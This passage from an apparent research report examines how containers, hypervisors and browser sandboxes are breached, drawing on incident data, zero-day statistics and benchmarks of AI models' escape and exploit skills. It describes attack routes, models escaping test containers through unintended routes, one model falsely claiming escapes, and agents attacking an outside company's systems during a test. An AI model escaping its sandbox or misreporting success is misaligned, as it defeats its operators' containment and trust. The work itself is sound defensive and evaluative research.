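TeamPCP used the same opening on a large scale in December 2025. According to The Hacker News (2026), its worm attacked exposed Docker engines, Kubernetes clusters and two other kinds of server software. *TeamPCP, An Emerging Force in the Cloud Native and Ransomware Landscape* (Morag, 2026) lists data theft, ransomware, extortion and cryptocurrency mining among the group's aims. The attackers had little need for exploits. Wiz, a cloud security company, says they started standard containers or jobs, which downloaded a script that installed tools for finding more victims.

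TeamPCP did use one software flaw. Morag and The Hacker News identify it as React2Shell, a flaw in the web framework React, while Wiz lists a different flaw in related software. In April 2026, researchers found a rival toolkit, PCPJack, that began by deleting TeamPCP's tools.

Attackers who come in through an open engine start outside any container, and the engine gives them as much access to the host as they request, so strictly speaking they do not escape. These campaigns are strong evidence that operators leave engines open, but they don't show how often code escapes a container.

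### A theft through a privileged pod

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) describes a case in which attackers got out of a container. Google attributes it, with moderate confidence, to a North Korean state group. The attackers persuaded a developer at a cryptocurrency company to download a file for a supposed open-source project. The developer copied it from a personal device to a work computer and ran it, which gave the attackers a way into the company's cloud.

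There the attackers changed the settings of the system that deploys the company's software, so that it wrote account tokens into its logs. One token belonged to a powerful account, which they used to enter a privileged pod and escape its container. Google's investigators think the attackers probably escaped without a kernel exploit, by using the pod's privileges and the account's control over the cluster. In another pod, the attackers found a database password stored in plain settings. They used it to reset the passwords of several valuable customer accounts and withdrew several million dollars from them.

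### Ransomware through the hypervisor's management system

Companies usually manage many hypervisors from one place. For VMware's ESXi this is vCenter, whose administrators can start, stop, copy or delete any virtual machine.

CrowdStrike has seen ransomware groups increasingly build versions of their software for the ESXi hypervisor since 2020. Encrypting a hypervisor's storage disables all its virtual machines at once, and security software inside them cannot stop it. *Ransomware Under Pressure* (Sadayappan, Riddle and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers targeted virtualization systems in about 43 percent of the ransomware cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 29 percent in 2024. It also gives a figure of "almost 20%" for 2025, perhaps counting only the cases where ransomware reached those systems, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

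The attackers in these cases mostly used management consoles and stolen or newly created accounts. One group wrote a script that logged in to vCenter, changed the hypervisors' passwords, deleted backups and shut down the virtual machines before encrypting them. Sadayappan and colleagues mention only one case in which attackers exploited a flaw in ESXi. That flaw let someone with enough rights in the company's user directory become an ESXi administrator, so exploiting it did not involve escaping from a virtual machine.

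Mandiant's *From Help Desk to Hypervisor* (2025) describes how one group, often called Scattered Spider, starts with a phone call and ends up controlling a company's hypervisors. A member calls the IT help desk, pretends to be an employee and gets a password reset. The group uses that account to search internal documents for the names of administrators, then calls again, pretending to be one of them. The second password gives it access to vCenter. Mandiant says the group's core methods do not rely on software exploits. In mid-2025 the group was attacking retailers, airlines and insurers.

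Reports of such attacks can make a hypervisor look weaker than it is. In June 2025, the ransomware group Akira encrypted virtual machines on Nutanix's hypervisor for the first time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Akira Ransomware Haul Surpasses $244M in Illicit Proceeds*. When FBI and CISA (2025) updated their advisory on Akira that November, they mentioned the attack and a software flaw in the same passage. In *Response to CISA Security Advisory Related to a Third-party Vulnerability*, Hammersley, Nutanix's head of product security, pointed out that the flaw was in a SonicWall firewall, not in the hypervisor.

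Spies also use the management system. Mandiant describes a Chinese group that logged in to vCenter with valid credentials, probably captured on a network device. The group copied virtual machines that held passwords and user directories, then read the copies while they were switched off, which triggered no alarms in the originals. Carrera (2026) gives advice in *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* on defending against intruders who stay in this layer, beneath the guests.

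Some attackers created their own virtual machines on a victim's hypervisor. The victim's security software was not installed in these machines, so their isolation hid the attackers from it.

### How common each route is

The first row of this table comes from Google Cloud's data on its own customers, and the others come from Mandiant's investigations. Each figure is the share of cases in which attackers first got in by the method in that row.

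| Cases | Exploited software flaws | Stolen or misused access | Misconfiguration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud customers, second half of 2025 | 44.5% | 27.2% | 25.9% |
| Major clouds and online services, second half of 2025 | 2% | 83% | 7% |
| Cloud break-ins, all of 2025 | 6% | 85% | Not listed |
| All break-ins, 2025 | 32% | 37% | Not listed |
| Ransomware, 2025 | About 33% | At least 21% | Not listed |

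For Google Cloud customers, the middle column covers weak or missing passwords, and the last column includes interfaces left open to the internet. In the next three rows, "stolen or misused access" combines phishing by phone or email, stolen credentials, dishonest insiders and break-ins through a supplier. The ransomware figure counts only stolen credentials.

The first two rows cover overlapping periods but show nearly opposite results, probably because the samples differ. Cryptocurrency mining gangs break into any server they can find, and a cloud company's own monitoring detects such cases. A company is more likely to call in Mandiant after losing valuable data, and in 2025 thieves often got such data by tricking staff over the phone.

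All of these figures come from a single vendor, since Google owns Mandiant. Google Cloud warns that its data covers only some of the activity it observed and may not represent all customers. Mandiant's annual figures draw on more than 500,000 hours of investigations, but they describe organisations that hired it, and the figures on entry routes include only cases where it could identify the route.

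The figures support the claim that attackers on cloud systems often get in without exploiting a flaw, although exploits were the most common single route across all of Mandiant's cases for the sixth year running. None of the figures measures how often attackers escaped from a sandbox, container or virtual machine. A stolen password is counted the same way whether it opens a mailbox or a hypervisor, and the exploited flaws were mostly in websites, firewalls and other internet-facing software.

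### What happens when the easy routes close

How often attackers use a route depends on what it costs them compared with the alternatives. Suppose a gang scans 1,000 servers, finds 50 with an open Docker engine, uses those 50 and moves on. The record would then contain 50 misconfigurations and no exploits, whether breaking into each of the other 950 would have cost $1,000 or $1 million.

When such openings become scarcer, attackers may turn to software flaws instead. In Google Cloud's figures, weak passwords, misconfigurations and exposed interfaces together accounted for 88 percent of break-ins in the first half of 2025 and 53 percent in the second, while the share from software flaws rose to 44.5 percent. Google Cloud puts that share at 2.9 percent in the first half, but it also gives 2.9 percent for one type of flaw alone, so the true share may have been higher. It can't have been above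 about 12 percent, because the other causes accounted for 88 percent.

Google thinks its safer default settings may have pushed attackers toward software flaws. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it. One route's share can fall just because another becomes more popular, and React2Shell gave attackers an unusually good new route in December. In Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026), a Google adviser cautions against assuming that AI caused the rise, since "a dozen more mundane answers may be correct".

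The attackers mainly used publicly known flaws in software that customers had installed and not updated. They did not turn to breaking hypervisors, and Google reports no breach of its core infrastructure. Finding a new way through an isolation boundary takes much more work, so most criminals have little reason to try it while easier routes remain.

A mining gang can skip a well-configured server and attack another. An attacker who wants one particular machine has fewer choices, and so does code already running inside a sandbox. If the settings are right and no useful credentials are within reach, that code can get out only by exploiting a flaw. The record of mining and ransomware attacks can't show how often it would succeed, because those attackers seldom had to exploit one.

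Nor do attackers always take the easiest route. The intruders that Huntress stopped used an escape even though they already had an administrator account.

### Why correct settings are hard to keep

An operator could close most of these openings by forbidding privileged containers, engine sockets and powerful accounts, but some useful software needs them. A build service, for example, has to start containers. The privileged pod in the North Korean case enforced the cluster's network rules and distributed its traffic, which ordinary pods usually lack the rights to do. Backup software needs access to every virtual machine it protects. In two recent cases, Mandiant found that attackers had taken over the backup system's account and used it to destroy the backups.

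Automated deployment creates a similar problem. In another case from Google Cloud's report, attackers stole a developer's access token for GitHub, where the company kept its code. GitHub updated the company's systems on Amazon's cloud through an account that could also create new roles. The attackers used that account to create an administrator role for themselves. They went from the stolen token to full control in less than 72 hours, then copied files and deleted production servers. They could not have gained control this way if the account had only been able to update existing systems.

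Correct settings can also change after someone has checked them. The North Korean group edited the cluster's configuration so that every new pod downloaded a backdoor when it started. Anyone whose account can change a boundary's settings can open the boundary, so operators have to protect such accounts as carefully as the boundary itself. Operators of AI test environments have also misconfigured them, in some cases leaving open an internet connection they thought they had closed.

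Automatic rules help prevent misconfiguration. One version of Google's container service blocks privileged pods, while customers using the standard version have to add that rule themselves. Google also recommends replacing permanent passwords with credentials that expire soon, which limits how long a thief can use them.

Mandiant recommends keeping hypervisor administrators' accounts in a separate directory, requiring phishing-resistant logins, and granting powerful rights only for as long as a task takes. It also advises turning off direct remote access to hypervisors, except through a monitored emergency procedure.

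## How often flaws are found, how long they last and how fast they are used

An attacker's chance of having a usable flaw on a given day inside a correctly configured sandbox depends on how often attackers find such flaws and how long each one keeps working. Nobody publishes these numbers for sandboxes, containers or virtual machines alone, so this section uses counts of flaws that cover other software too.

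### Zero-days that attackers used

Google, which publishes the best-known count of zero-days used against real victims, recorded 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Charrier et al.).

These counts cover every kind of software. In 2025, operating systems for computers and phones accounted for 44 percent of the flaws and browsers for less than 10 percent. Business products made up 48 percent, the highest share so far, and about half of those were security and networking products such as firewalls. Attackers use a firewall flaw to get into a company's network, which is a different task from escaping a sandbox. The Chrome escapes and VMware flaws described earlier make up about eight of the 90, and exploit chains for phones would add some more.

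Google could identify the attackers for only 42 of the 90 zero-days exploited in 2025. Companies that sell spyware used or probably used 18 of these, and government espionage groups 15, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Criminals used the other nine. The spyware companies mainly attacked phones and browsers, while the espionage groups preferred routers, firewalls and similar devices. A Google engineer told The Record that most of these companies sell primarily to governments, so governments probably paid for much of the known work on escaping browser sandboxes.

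### Why the totals keep changing

Google has revised its counts of zero-days exploited in the wild several times. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gave 97 for that year. *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024* (SecurityWeek, 2025) gave a slightly higher figure for 2023, and the latest review raised it again. Mandiant published separate counts for 2021 and 2022.

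| Year | Earlier counts | Count in Google's latest review |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 81 (Mandiant), 106 (Google) | No exact figure, but at most about 100 |
| 2022 | 55 (Mandiant), 63 (Google) | No exact figure, but at least about 60 |
| 2023 | 97, then 98 | 100 |
| 2024 | 75 | 78 |
| 2025 | None | 90 |

The figures for 2021 and 2022 differ partly because two teams used separate methods. Google must also have lowered its figure for 2021 or changed how it counts, because Stone and Sadowski called that year's 106 the record, while Charrier and colleagues now give the record to 2023. The small increases in the figures for 2023 and 2024 are easier to explain, since investigators keep finding old attacks. Mandiant warned in its review of 2022 that its numbers might change for this reason.

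Revisions add only the attacks that somebody eventually notices. Better investigation can also raise a total when attackers have done nothing new. Google counted 17 zero-days in mobile operating systems in 2023, nine in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Charrier and colleagues attribute part of the latest rise to researchers recovering more complete exploit chains, where they had sometimes found only one flaw before. They also think their count of 14 for devices at the edge of a network is too low, because most such devices cannot run software that would detect an attack. Hypervisors often cannot run it either.

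The total also depends on which organisation is counting. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 495 flaws, old and new, for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239 exploited flaws for the same six months, and the US agency CISA listed 82. Comparisons between years therefore need figures from the same organisation, preferably from the same edition of its report.

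### How soon attackers use a flaw

Mandiant publishes an average "time to exploit", the time from the release of a flaw's fix to the first known attack on the flaw. It is negative for flaws that were attacked before the fix was released.

| Period | Average | Starting point, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | Public disclosure |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | Public disclosure |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | Release of a patch |
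| 2023 | 5 days | Release of a patch |
| 2024 | −1 day | Release of a patch |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) | Release of a patch |

The first two values come from SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, the next two from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Flaws are often disclosed and patched on the same day, so the change of starting point may make little difference.

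The mix of zero-days and n-days matters more. Suppose attackers use every zero-day 20 days before its patch and every n-day 20 days after. With five of each, the average time to exploit is zero days. With seven zero-days and three n-days, it is −8 days, although no attacker has become faster. Mandiant's sample for 2023 contained 97 zero-days and 41 n-days, a wider gap than in earlier years (matthewnichols, 2024, *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*). The change in mix therefore probably explains part of the fall to five days, though Mandiant also found that attackers had become quicker to exploit n-days.

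A single flaw exploited long before its patch can also shift the average. If someone used a flaw 488 days before its patch, as the earliest date in the VMware toolkit might suggest, that flaw alone would lower the average of 100 flaws by almost five days. The dates are also uncertain. According to CPO Magazine's *Mandiant*, victims often report only the month or quarter of an attack, or nothing at all.

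VulnCheck measures the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day the CVE entry was published. That share rose from 23.6 percent in 2024 to about 29 percent in 2025 (Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*), then fell to 23.4 percent in the first half of 2026, so the figures do not show attackers getting steadily faster. In about 30 percent of the cases from 2026, the first evidence of an attack came more than a year after publication (VulnCheck).

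Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* shows that the median time until CISA lists a flaw as exploited fell from 8.5 days to five. Faster work at CISA could explain some of that fall.

How soon attackers use a flaw also depends on how hard it is to exploit. According to Help Net Security, Mandiant compared two flaws from 2023. One let attackers bypass the login of a payment plug-in for websites, and they exploited it on a large scale soon after an exploit was available. The other was a memory-corruption flaw in Fortinet's VPN software, which required attackers to get past several protections. They took much longer to exploit it, despite immediate publicity and public exploits. Most escapes from hypervisors and browsers resemble the Fortinet flaw, so an average dominated by simpler flaws probably makes attackers look faster at escapes than they are.

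### How a fix reveals the flaw

A patch shows an attacker where to look for a flaw. If the new version of a program checks a length that the old version did not, the old version probably fails when that length is wrong. The attacker still has to find a way to reach that code and exploit it, but no longer has to search the whole program. If the software is open source, the attacker can read the change in the source code. Otherwise, the attacker can compare the machine code of the two versions.

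A fix can reveal a flaw to attackers even if the company doesn't announce it. Charrier and colleagues describe a flaw in a SonicWall remote-access device that the company fixed in March 2024 without announcing it or requesting a CVE. In late 2025, Google obtained an exploit chain that used the flaw. Anyone who compared the software before and after the fix could have found the flaw, while customers had no particular reason to update quickly.

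More groups often start exploiting a flaw once a fix is public. Help Net Security reported that at least two groups used the SharePoint flaws from the 2025 hacking contest before Microsoft's late-July patches, and three more did afterwards.

The patch gap, the time between a fix becoming visible and reaching the systems that need it, varies with how the software gets to its users:

- **Chrome** downloads updates by itself but has to restart to use them. Until then, attackers may be able to see the fix in Chromium's public code.
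- **Products that contain Chrome's engine** have a longer gap, because each maker has to adopt Google's fix, test it and release an update. Edge, Node.js and many desktop applications are in this position. A container image that includes a browser keeps the old version until somebody rebuilds the image.
- **The Linux kernel** passes through more hands. Developers merge a fix, copy it to older versions and leave each distribution to package it, after which the operator usually has to restart the machine. These steps help explain why the fix for Januscape, the KVM escape, took weeks to reach users.
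- **Hypervisors** are awkward to update because the operator first has to move or stop every guest on the host. This may be one reason why ransomware groups could still use an old VMware flaw in 2026.

### How long flaws stay secret

In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation published a study of more than 200 zero-day exploits, many of which were still secret. On average, an exploit and the flaw it used lasted 6.9 years after discovery. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection. By these figures, someone who keeps a flaw secret can expect it to last a long time, and fixing one flaw will seldom remove one that an opponent holds.

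The data ended in 2016 and came from a limited set of exploits, so the averages may not apply to today's browsers or hypervisors. More recent flaws have also survived for years. The 2026 kernel and KVM flaws described earlier had been in the code for between about two and almost 16 years. But attackers may not have known about a flaw for as long as it has existed. Januscape could have been usable for almost 16 years without anyone having used it.

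Rediscovery now looks more common than RAND's figure suggests, at least where many people are searching. As many as ten researchers received credit for the second escape from n8n, and one researcher's report to Mozilla spoiled several other entries for Pwn2Own. Neither case gives a yearly rate, and contestants tend to study the same targets at the same time. AI tools probably increase the overlap, because two people who run the same model on the same code may well get the same results.

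Faster rediscovery hurts those who hoard flaws. *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (Schneier, 2024) quotes an argument that zero-days are less useful to attackers when defenders shorten the time these flaws last. Attackers can replenish their supply, though. Charrier and colleagues warn that a Chinese group's thefts from technology companies may have included source code, which the group could search for new flaws in those companies' products.

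### What an escape costs

Prices are another rough measure of difficulty. In 2024, the exploit broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for an attack that takes over an iPhone and up to $3 million for one on Chrome. Its 2019 prices went no higher than $3 million. Google's top reward for a Chrome exploit that runs code outside the sandbox was $250,000 in 2024, the same amount it later paid for Januscape.

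A broker such as Crowdfense pays for secrecy and for a reliable attack that its customers can use for months, whereas a software company such as Google fixes the flaw. Demand also affects the price, because governments will pay a great deal to read one person's phone and a KVM escape is no use for that. The gap between Crowdfense's prices and Google's therefore does not mean that the broker was buying something ten times as difficult. The rise in Crowdfense's prices since 2019 fits the view that phones have become harder to attack, but growing demand would also have raised them.

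The price someone accepts for an exploit is a rough ceiling on what it cost them to make. Hyunwoo Kim presumably would not have spent much more than $250,000 worth of effort on Januscape. An attacker able to do the same work would not need to pay a broker's price. At these figures, many companies and criminal groups could afford a KVM escape, not only governments.

### What AI-assisted discovery changed in 2026

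People and AI tools together are now finding flaws much faster. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August (Mascellino, 2026, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*). Those Google rates as high-risk rose from 131 to 350 a month (Woollacott, 2026, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*). AI does not explain the whole increase. More organisations can now issue CVE identifiers, which alone adds entries, according to Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks such figures.

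Attacks have increased too, but by less:

| Monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws | 10.5 | 18 |
| Of these, zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Of these, n-days (by subtraction) | 2.5 | 7 |

Attackers exploited a total of 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig (2026), in *Google*). Zero-days jumped to 22 in August, from an average of between nine and ten a month over the previous seven months. One month doesn't establish a trend, but if August turns out to be typical, the yearly total will far exceed any in Google's series.

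N-days nearly tripled, which makes the patch gap more dangerous. Google's analysts think attackers may be using AI to compare versions of a program and turn patches into exploits, since this can be easier than finding new flaws, but they have not shown how much of the growth this explains. In one case they describe, an AI agent from Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within the week.

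Half of the flaws that Google considers likely AI discoveries let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 percent of the rest. Mascellino reports that Google attributes this mostly to researchers pointing their AI agents at important software. The difference therefore reflects where people are searching more than what AI is good at finding.

Few of the flaws found with AI have led to known attacks. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 percent, about the same as the 1.4 percent it gives for all flaws. Both figures could rise, because attackers often start using a flaw long after its publication.

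Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses AI to find flaws in important software, has produced more than 23,000 findings. Only 126 have become published CVEs, and attackers have exploited one of those, according to VulnCheck. Some of the remaining findings will be duplicates or harmless bugs. But anyone with a similarly capable model could also find any real flaws among them that are still unfixed.

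Attackers are also starting to develop zero-days with AI. In May 2026 Google reported the first case it had identified (Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*). According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a criminal group had an exploit that bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, and planned to use it on a large scale. The group's own mistakes probably interfered with that plan, and the tool's maker has fixed the flaw. The exploit did not cross an isolation boundary.

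deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to make code harder to exploit than ever in the end, once developers use it routinely. Until then, deSouza sees a critical period of risk. The figures up to August fit the second part of this forecast better than the first.

### A simple model of open flaws

If an attacker finds an average of *r* usable flaws in a boundary each year, and each stays usable for *L* years, the attacker has an average of *r* × *L* usable flaws at any time. For example, an attacker who finds two flaws a year that each last six months has an average of one usable flaw at any time.

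An average of one does not mean that there is always one. If flaws turn up at random times and independently of each other, the chance that none is open at a given moment is *e*^(−*rL*), where *e* is about 2.718. For an average of one, that is 37 percent. The rates and lifetimes in this table are illustrations, not measurements:

| Flaws found per year | Each lasts 1 month | Each lasts 6 months | Each lasts 3 years | Each lasts 7 years |
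|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99% | 95% | 74% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 96% | 78% | 22% | 3% |
| 2 | 85% | 37% | 0.2% | Almost 0% |

If flaws last seven years, which is close to RAND's average, an attacker who finds only one every ten years has an even chance of having a working one at any given time. Halving how long flaws last helps a defender as much as halving the rate at which the attacker finds them.

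Faster patching shortens only the part of a flaw's lifetime that comes after the flaw becomes known. If an attacker finds a flaw every two years and keeps each one secret for three, installing patches within a week instead of a month raises the chance that no flaw is open at a given time only from 21 to 22 percent. Faster patching helps much more against an attacker who relies on n-days. If four suitable flaws become public each year and each stays unpatched for three weeks, the chance that none is open is 79 percent. Patching within three days raises it to 97 percent.

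An attacker who can wait does better than the table suggests. In the case with a 78 percent chance that no flaw is open at a given moment, the chance that none is open at any point during a two-year stay is only 29 percent. Adding a second boundary lowers the attacker's chances. If each boundary has an open flaw 63 percent of the time, both have one 40 percent of the time. At 10 percent each, that falls to 1 percent.

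Several of the model's assumptions fail in practice. One is that flaws are found independently. People learn from one discovery where to search for more, as probably happened with KVM's page-table code, so discoveries cluster. For the same average number of open flaws, clustering means more time with none open and more time with several open at once.

Two boundaries may also fail together. For example, a flaw in KVM may let an attacker bypass the restrictions on the device process. Multiplying the two boundaries' chances of failure would then make the host look safer than it is.

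The rate isn't constant either. Suppose AI raises it from 0.5 to two flaws a year while each flaw still lasts three years. Within six months, the chance that no flaw is open falls from 22 to about 11 percent. If defenders then use the same tools to find and fix old flaws, flaws won't last as long and the chance will rise again. There may also eventually be fewer old flaws left to find, which the model leaves out.

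The rate at which attackers find flaws is the hardest number to provide, because it depends on the attacker and the configuration. A worldwide count of flaws is too high an estimate for most attackers, since they do not share what they find. It is also too low for all attackers combined, because it leaves out flaws that someone has used without getting caught.

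## How well AI models escape in tests

Researchers can give an AI model the same task many times and count its successes, but they can't easily measure how often a human attacker finds a usable flaw. In most published tests, the model only has to exploit a flaw that people have already found, though in a few recent ones it also has to find the flaw.

### SandboxEscapeBench

Marchand and colleagues at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute built SandboxEscapeBench to test how well models escape from containers. In each trial, the model gets a command line, usually as root, in a container running inside a virtual machine. It succeeds if it reads a secret text stored outside the container. A model that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, which should protect the researchers' own computers.

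The model knows that it has to escape and has permission to try, but not which weakness to look for. The 18 tasks use known weaknesses from three layers:

| Layer | Tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestration (Kubernetes) | 4 | An account with too many rights, flaws in Kubernetes software |
| Container runtime | 8 | Privileged mode, an exposed Docker socket, two old runc flaws |
| Kernel | 6 | Dirty Pipe and other old kernel flaws |

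A security expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5, and two others rated the tasks independently as a check. A level 1 task should take a specialist less than ten minutes, and a level 5 task one to two hours.

In the first round, each model had five trials per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per trial. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in 50 percent of its trials and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 49 percent. Both succeeded in 40 percent of trials at level 3, but no model solved a task at level 4 or 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

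The large models reliably solved the easiest tasks, which were mostly misconfigurations of the kind that cryptomining gangs exploit. Operators therefore cannot rely on an agent overlooking an exposed Docker socket.

A low score did not always mean that a model lacked the skill. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 27 percent of its trials, although it is newer than GPT-5. In 92 percent of its failures, it stopped before using all its tokens. DeepSeek-R1 often claimed to have escaped when it had not, and submitted an average of 21 wrong answers per trial.

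Marchand and colleagues give two success figures for Opus 4.5 at a limit of 2.5 million tokens. It succeeded in 49 percent of all its trials. The other figure, 56 percent, appears next to the share of tasks that a newer model solved at least once, so it probably means that Opus 4.5 solved ten of the 18 tasks at least once. If so, Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 44 of its 50 trials on those ten tasks and in none on the other eight, and more attempts at the same token limit would have helped it little.

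### Claude Mythos Preview solves every task

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Marchand and colleagues tested Mythos Preview and several other new models with a limit of 100 million tokens per trial, 40 times the earlier limit. Mythos Preview solved every task, including the five at levels 4 and 5, at least once in five trials.

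It failed in 14 of its 90 trials, a success rate of about 84 percent. Opus 4.6 failed in 31 trials with the same limit, a success rate of about 66 percent. The larger limit can't explain the difference between these two models, but it probably explains part of the improvement since Opus 4.5.

In many of the failures, the model had crashed its own environment while trying an exploit and could not run any more commands:

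| Model | Failed trials | Failed trials in which the environment crashed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 14 | 14 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31 | 20 (65%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 30 | 19 (63%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 32 | 15 (47%) |

Most of the crashes affected only the container or the software running it, but in some the whole virtual machine stopped responding, typically after an attack on the kernel.

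Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failed escape because in real use it would attract attention and stop the agent. But a crash is poor evidence that the container would have kept the model in. A model that crashes the kernel has often reached the flawed code, and an attacker who can start another container can try again.

### Larger budgets and unplanned routes

Each tenfold increase in the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A model that fails with 100,000 tokens may therefore succeed with ten million. On the harder tasks, the newer models eventually stopped improving, largely because of crashes, so their highest possible success rate is unclear.

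Telling a model about the weakness also helped. With fewer than 100,000 tokens, this hint greatly improved the performance of both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which suggests that they spent much of their early effort finding the weakness. With more tokens, the hint roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but made little difference to GPT-5.

While developing the tests, the researchers discovered that models had found four unplanned ways out. Two relied on default login details that still worked on the virtual machine. In the other two, the model exploited an easier kernel flaw than the one the task was about. The researchers closed all four routes. The AI Security Institute's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* points out that such gaps appear even in containers that security-conscious teams design. An operator who fixes one known flaw may likewise leave an easier one open.

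### What the benchmark leaves out

SandboxEscapeBench measures whether a model can exploit a weakness that the researchers deliberately included, not how often real containers have such weaknesses. Every successful escape in the first round used a publicly known weakness, according to the AI Security Institute. Some of the kernel flaws date from 2016 and 2017, so the models had probably seen descriptions of them in training, and up-to-date software would not contain them.

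Nobody was monitoring the container, so the models did not have to avoid detection. The test also excluded attacks through the hypervisor or the hardware. Mythos Preview's perfect record therefore does not show that it could escape from a patched, carefully configured container, let alone a virtual machine.

The test may also underestimate some models because they used a simple set-up without web search or long-term memory. Marchand and colleagues think better tools might improve the models' results.

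### Exploits for Firefox and the Linux kernel

Escaping an up-to-date system requires finding a new flaw and writing a working exploit for it, which are separate skills. *Reverse engineering Claude's CVE-2026-2796 exploit* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that by March 2026, Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. But it could rarely exploit what it found, and produced only two working exploits in several hundred attempts on flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine.

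Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced working exploits 181 times, though many of these probably used the same flaws. Firefox's developers had already fixed the flaws, and the target was a test program that imitated the browser's renderer without the process sandbox around it. The exploits therefore correspond to the first part of a browser attack, and a real attacker would still have had to escape the sandbox.

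Mythos Preview also did that in separate work on new flaws, where it wrote the four-flaw exploit mentioned earlier, which escaped both sandboxes. People helped with some of its browser attacks. In one case, the model found the first flaws and wrote the first part of the exploit by itself. Anthropic's researchers then worked with it to add a sandbox escape and another flaw, producing a web page that could write to the kernel of a visitor's computer. Carlini and colleagues do not make clear whether this was the four-flaw exploit, so that exploit is better evidence of what the model can do with expert help than of what it can do alone.

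Mythos Preview wrote nearly a dozen Linux exploits that combined two to four flaws to give an ordinary user root access. It also found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the kernel's code. Carlini and colleagues attribute this failure to the kernel's layers of defence. The model also failed to exploit the memory flaw it found in a hypervisor.

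In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a list of 100 known kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and successfully exploited more than half of them. One of the more complex exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Many of these exploits might not work from inside a container. The two that Anthropic published need a network-administration right that most hardened systems withhold.

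### ExploitBench and ExploitGym

Two tests from May 2026 measure exploit-writing more systematically. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses 41 known flaws in V8, with V8's normal defences on, including the heap sandbox. The model receives the flawed code and the fix, and a program checks how far it gets on a 16-step scale, from reaching the flawed code to running arbitrary code.

The eight publicly available models could usually reach the flaw and often cause a crash. Of these, only GPT-5.5 got past the heap sandbox, and only for one flaw. Mythos Preview, which was not publicly available, used 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of the same tests, puts Mythos Preview's total at 21 after adding runs in which the test program prompted the model to keep going or to finish in time.

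One of Mythos Preview's exploits was more reliable than any public exploit for the same flaw. Lee had once discussed the same approach with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex. So in this case, the model was probably not just repeating published work.

These results also help in judging the strength of the heap sandbox, which is hard to do from known attacks. The sandbox seems to be a serious obstacle for most models, but Mythos Preview got past it for more than half of the flaws tested. The test used old versions of V8, so some of those successes may have relied on heap-sandbox flaws that Google has since fixed.

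ExploitGym is broader but easier in one respect. It covers 898 known flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel, and some important defences were off in the main runs. Cheng and colleagues report how many exploits two Anthropic models produced with a time limit of two hours per flaw:

| Model | Exploits using the intended flaw | All successful exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 36 |
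| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 226 |

Almost a third of Mythos Preview's successes on ExploitGym used a different flaw from the one it had been given, just as models found unplanned ways out of the containers. OpenAI's agents were taking the same test when they attacked another company's systems in July 2026.

Anthropic ran its own models in these tests, but other evidence supports the results. Lee and Brumley checked the ExploitBench transcripts. The research group Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development.

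### Results for current models

Anthropic's later models have made smaller gains. Anthropic rated Mythos 5, from June 2026, only modestly above Mythos Preview on cybersecurity tests. It reports that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5, and that Opus 5 is better than earlier Opus models at finding flaws but substantially worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting them.

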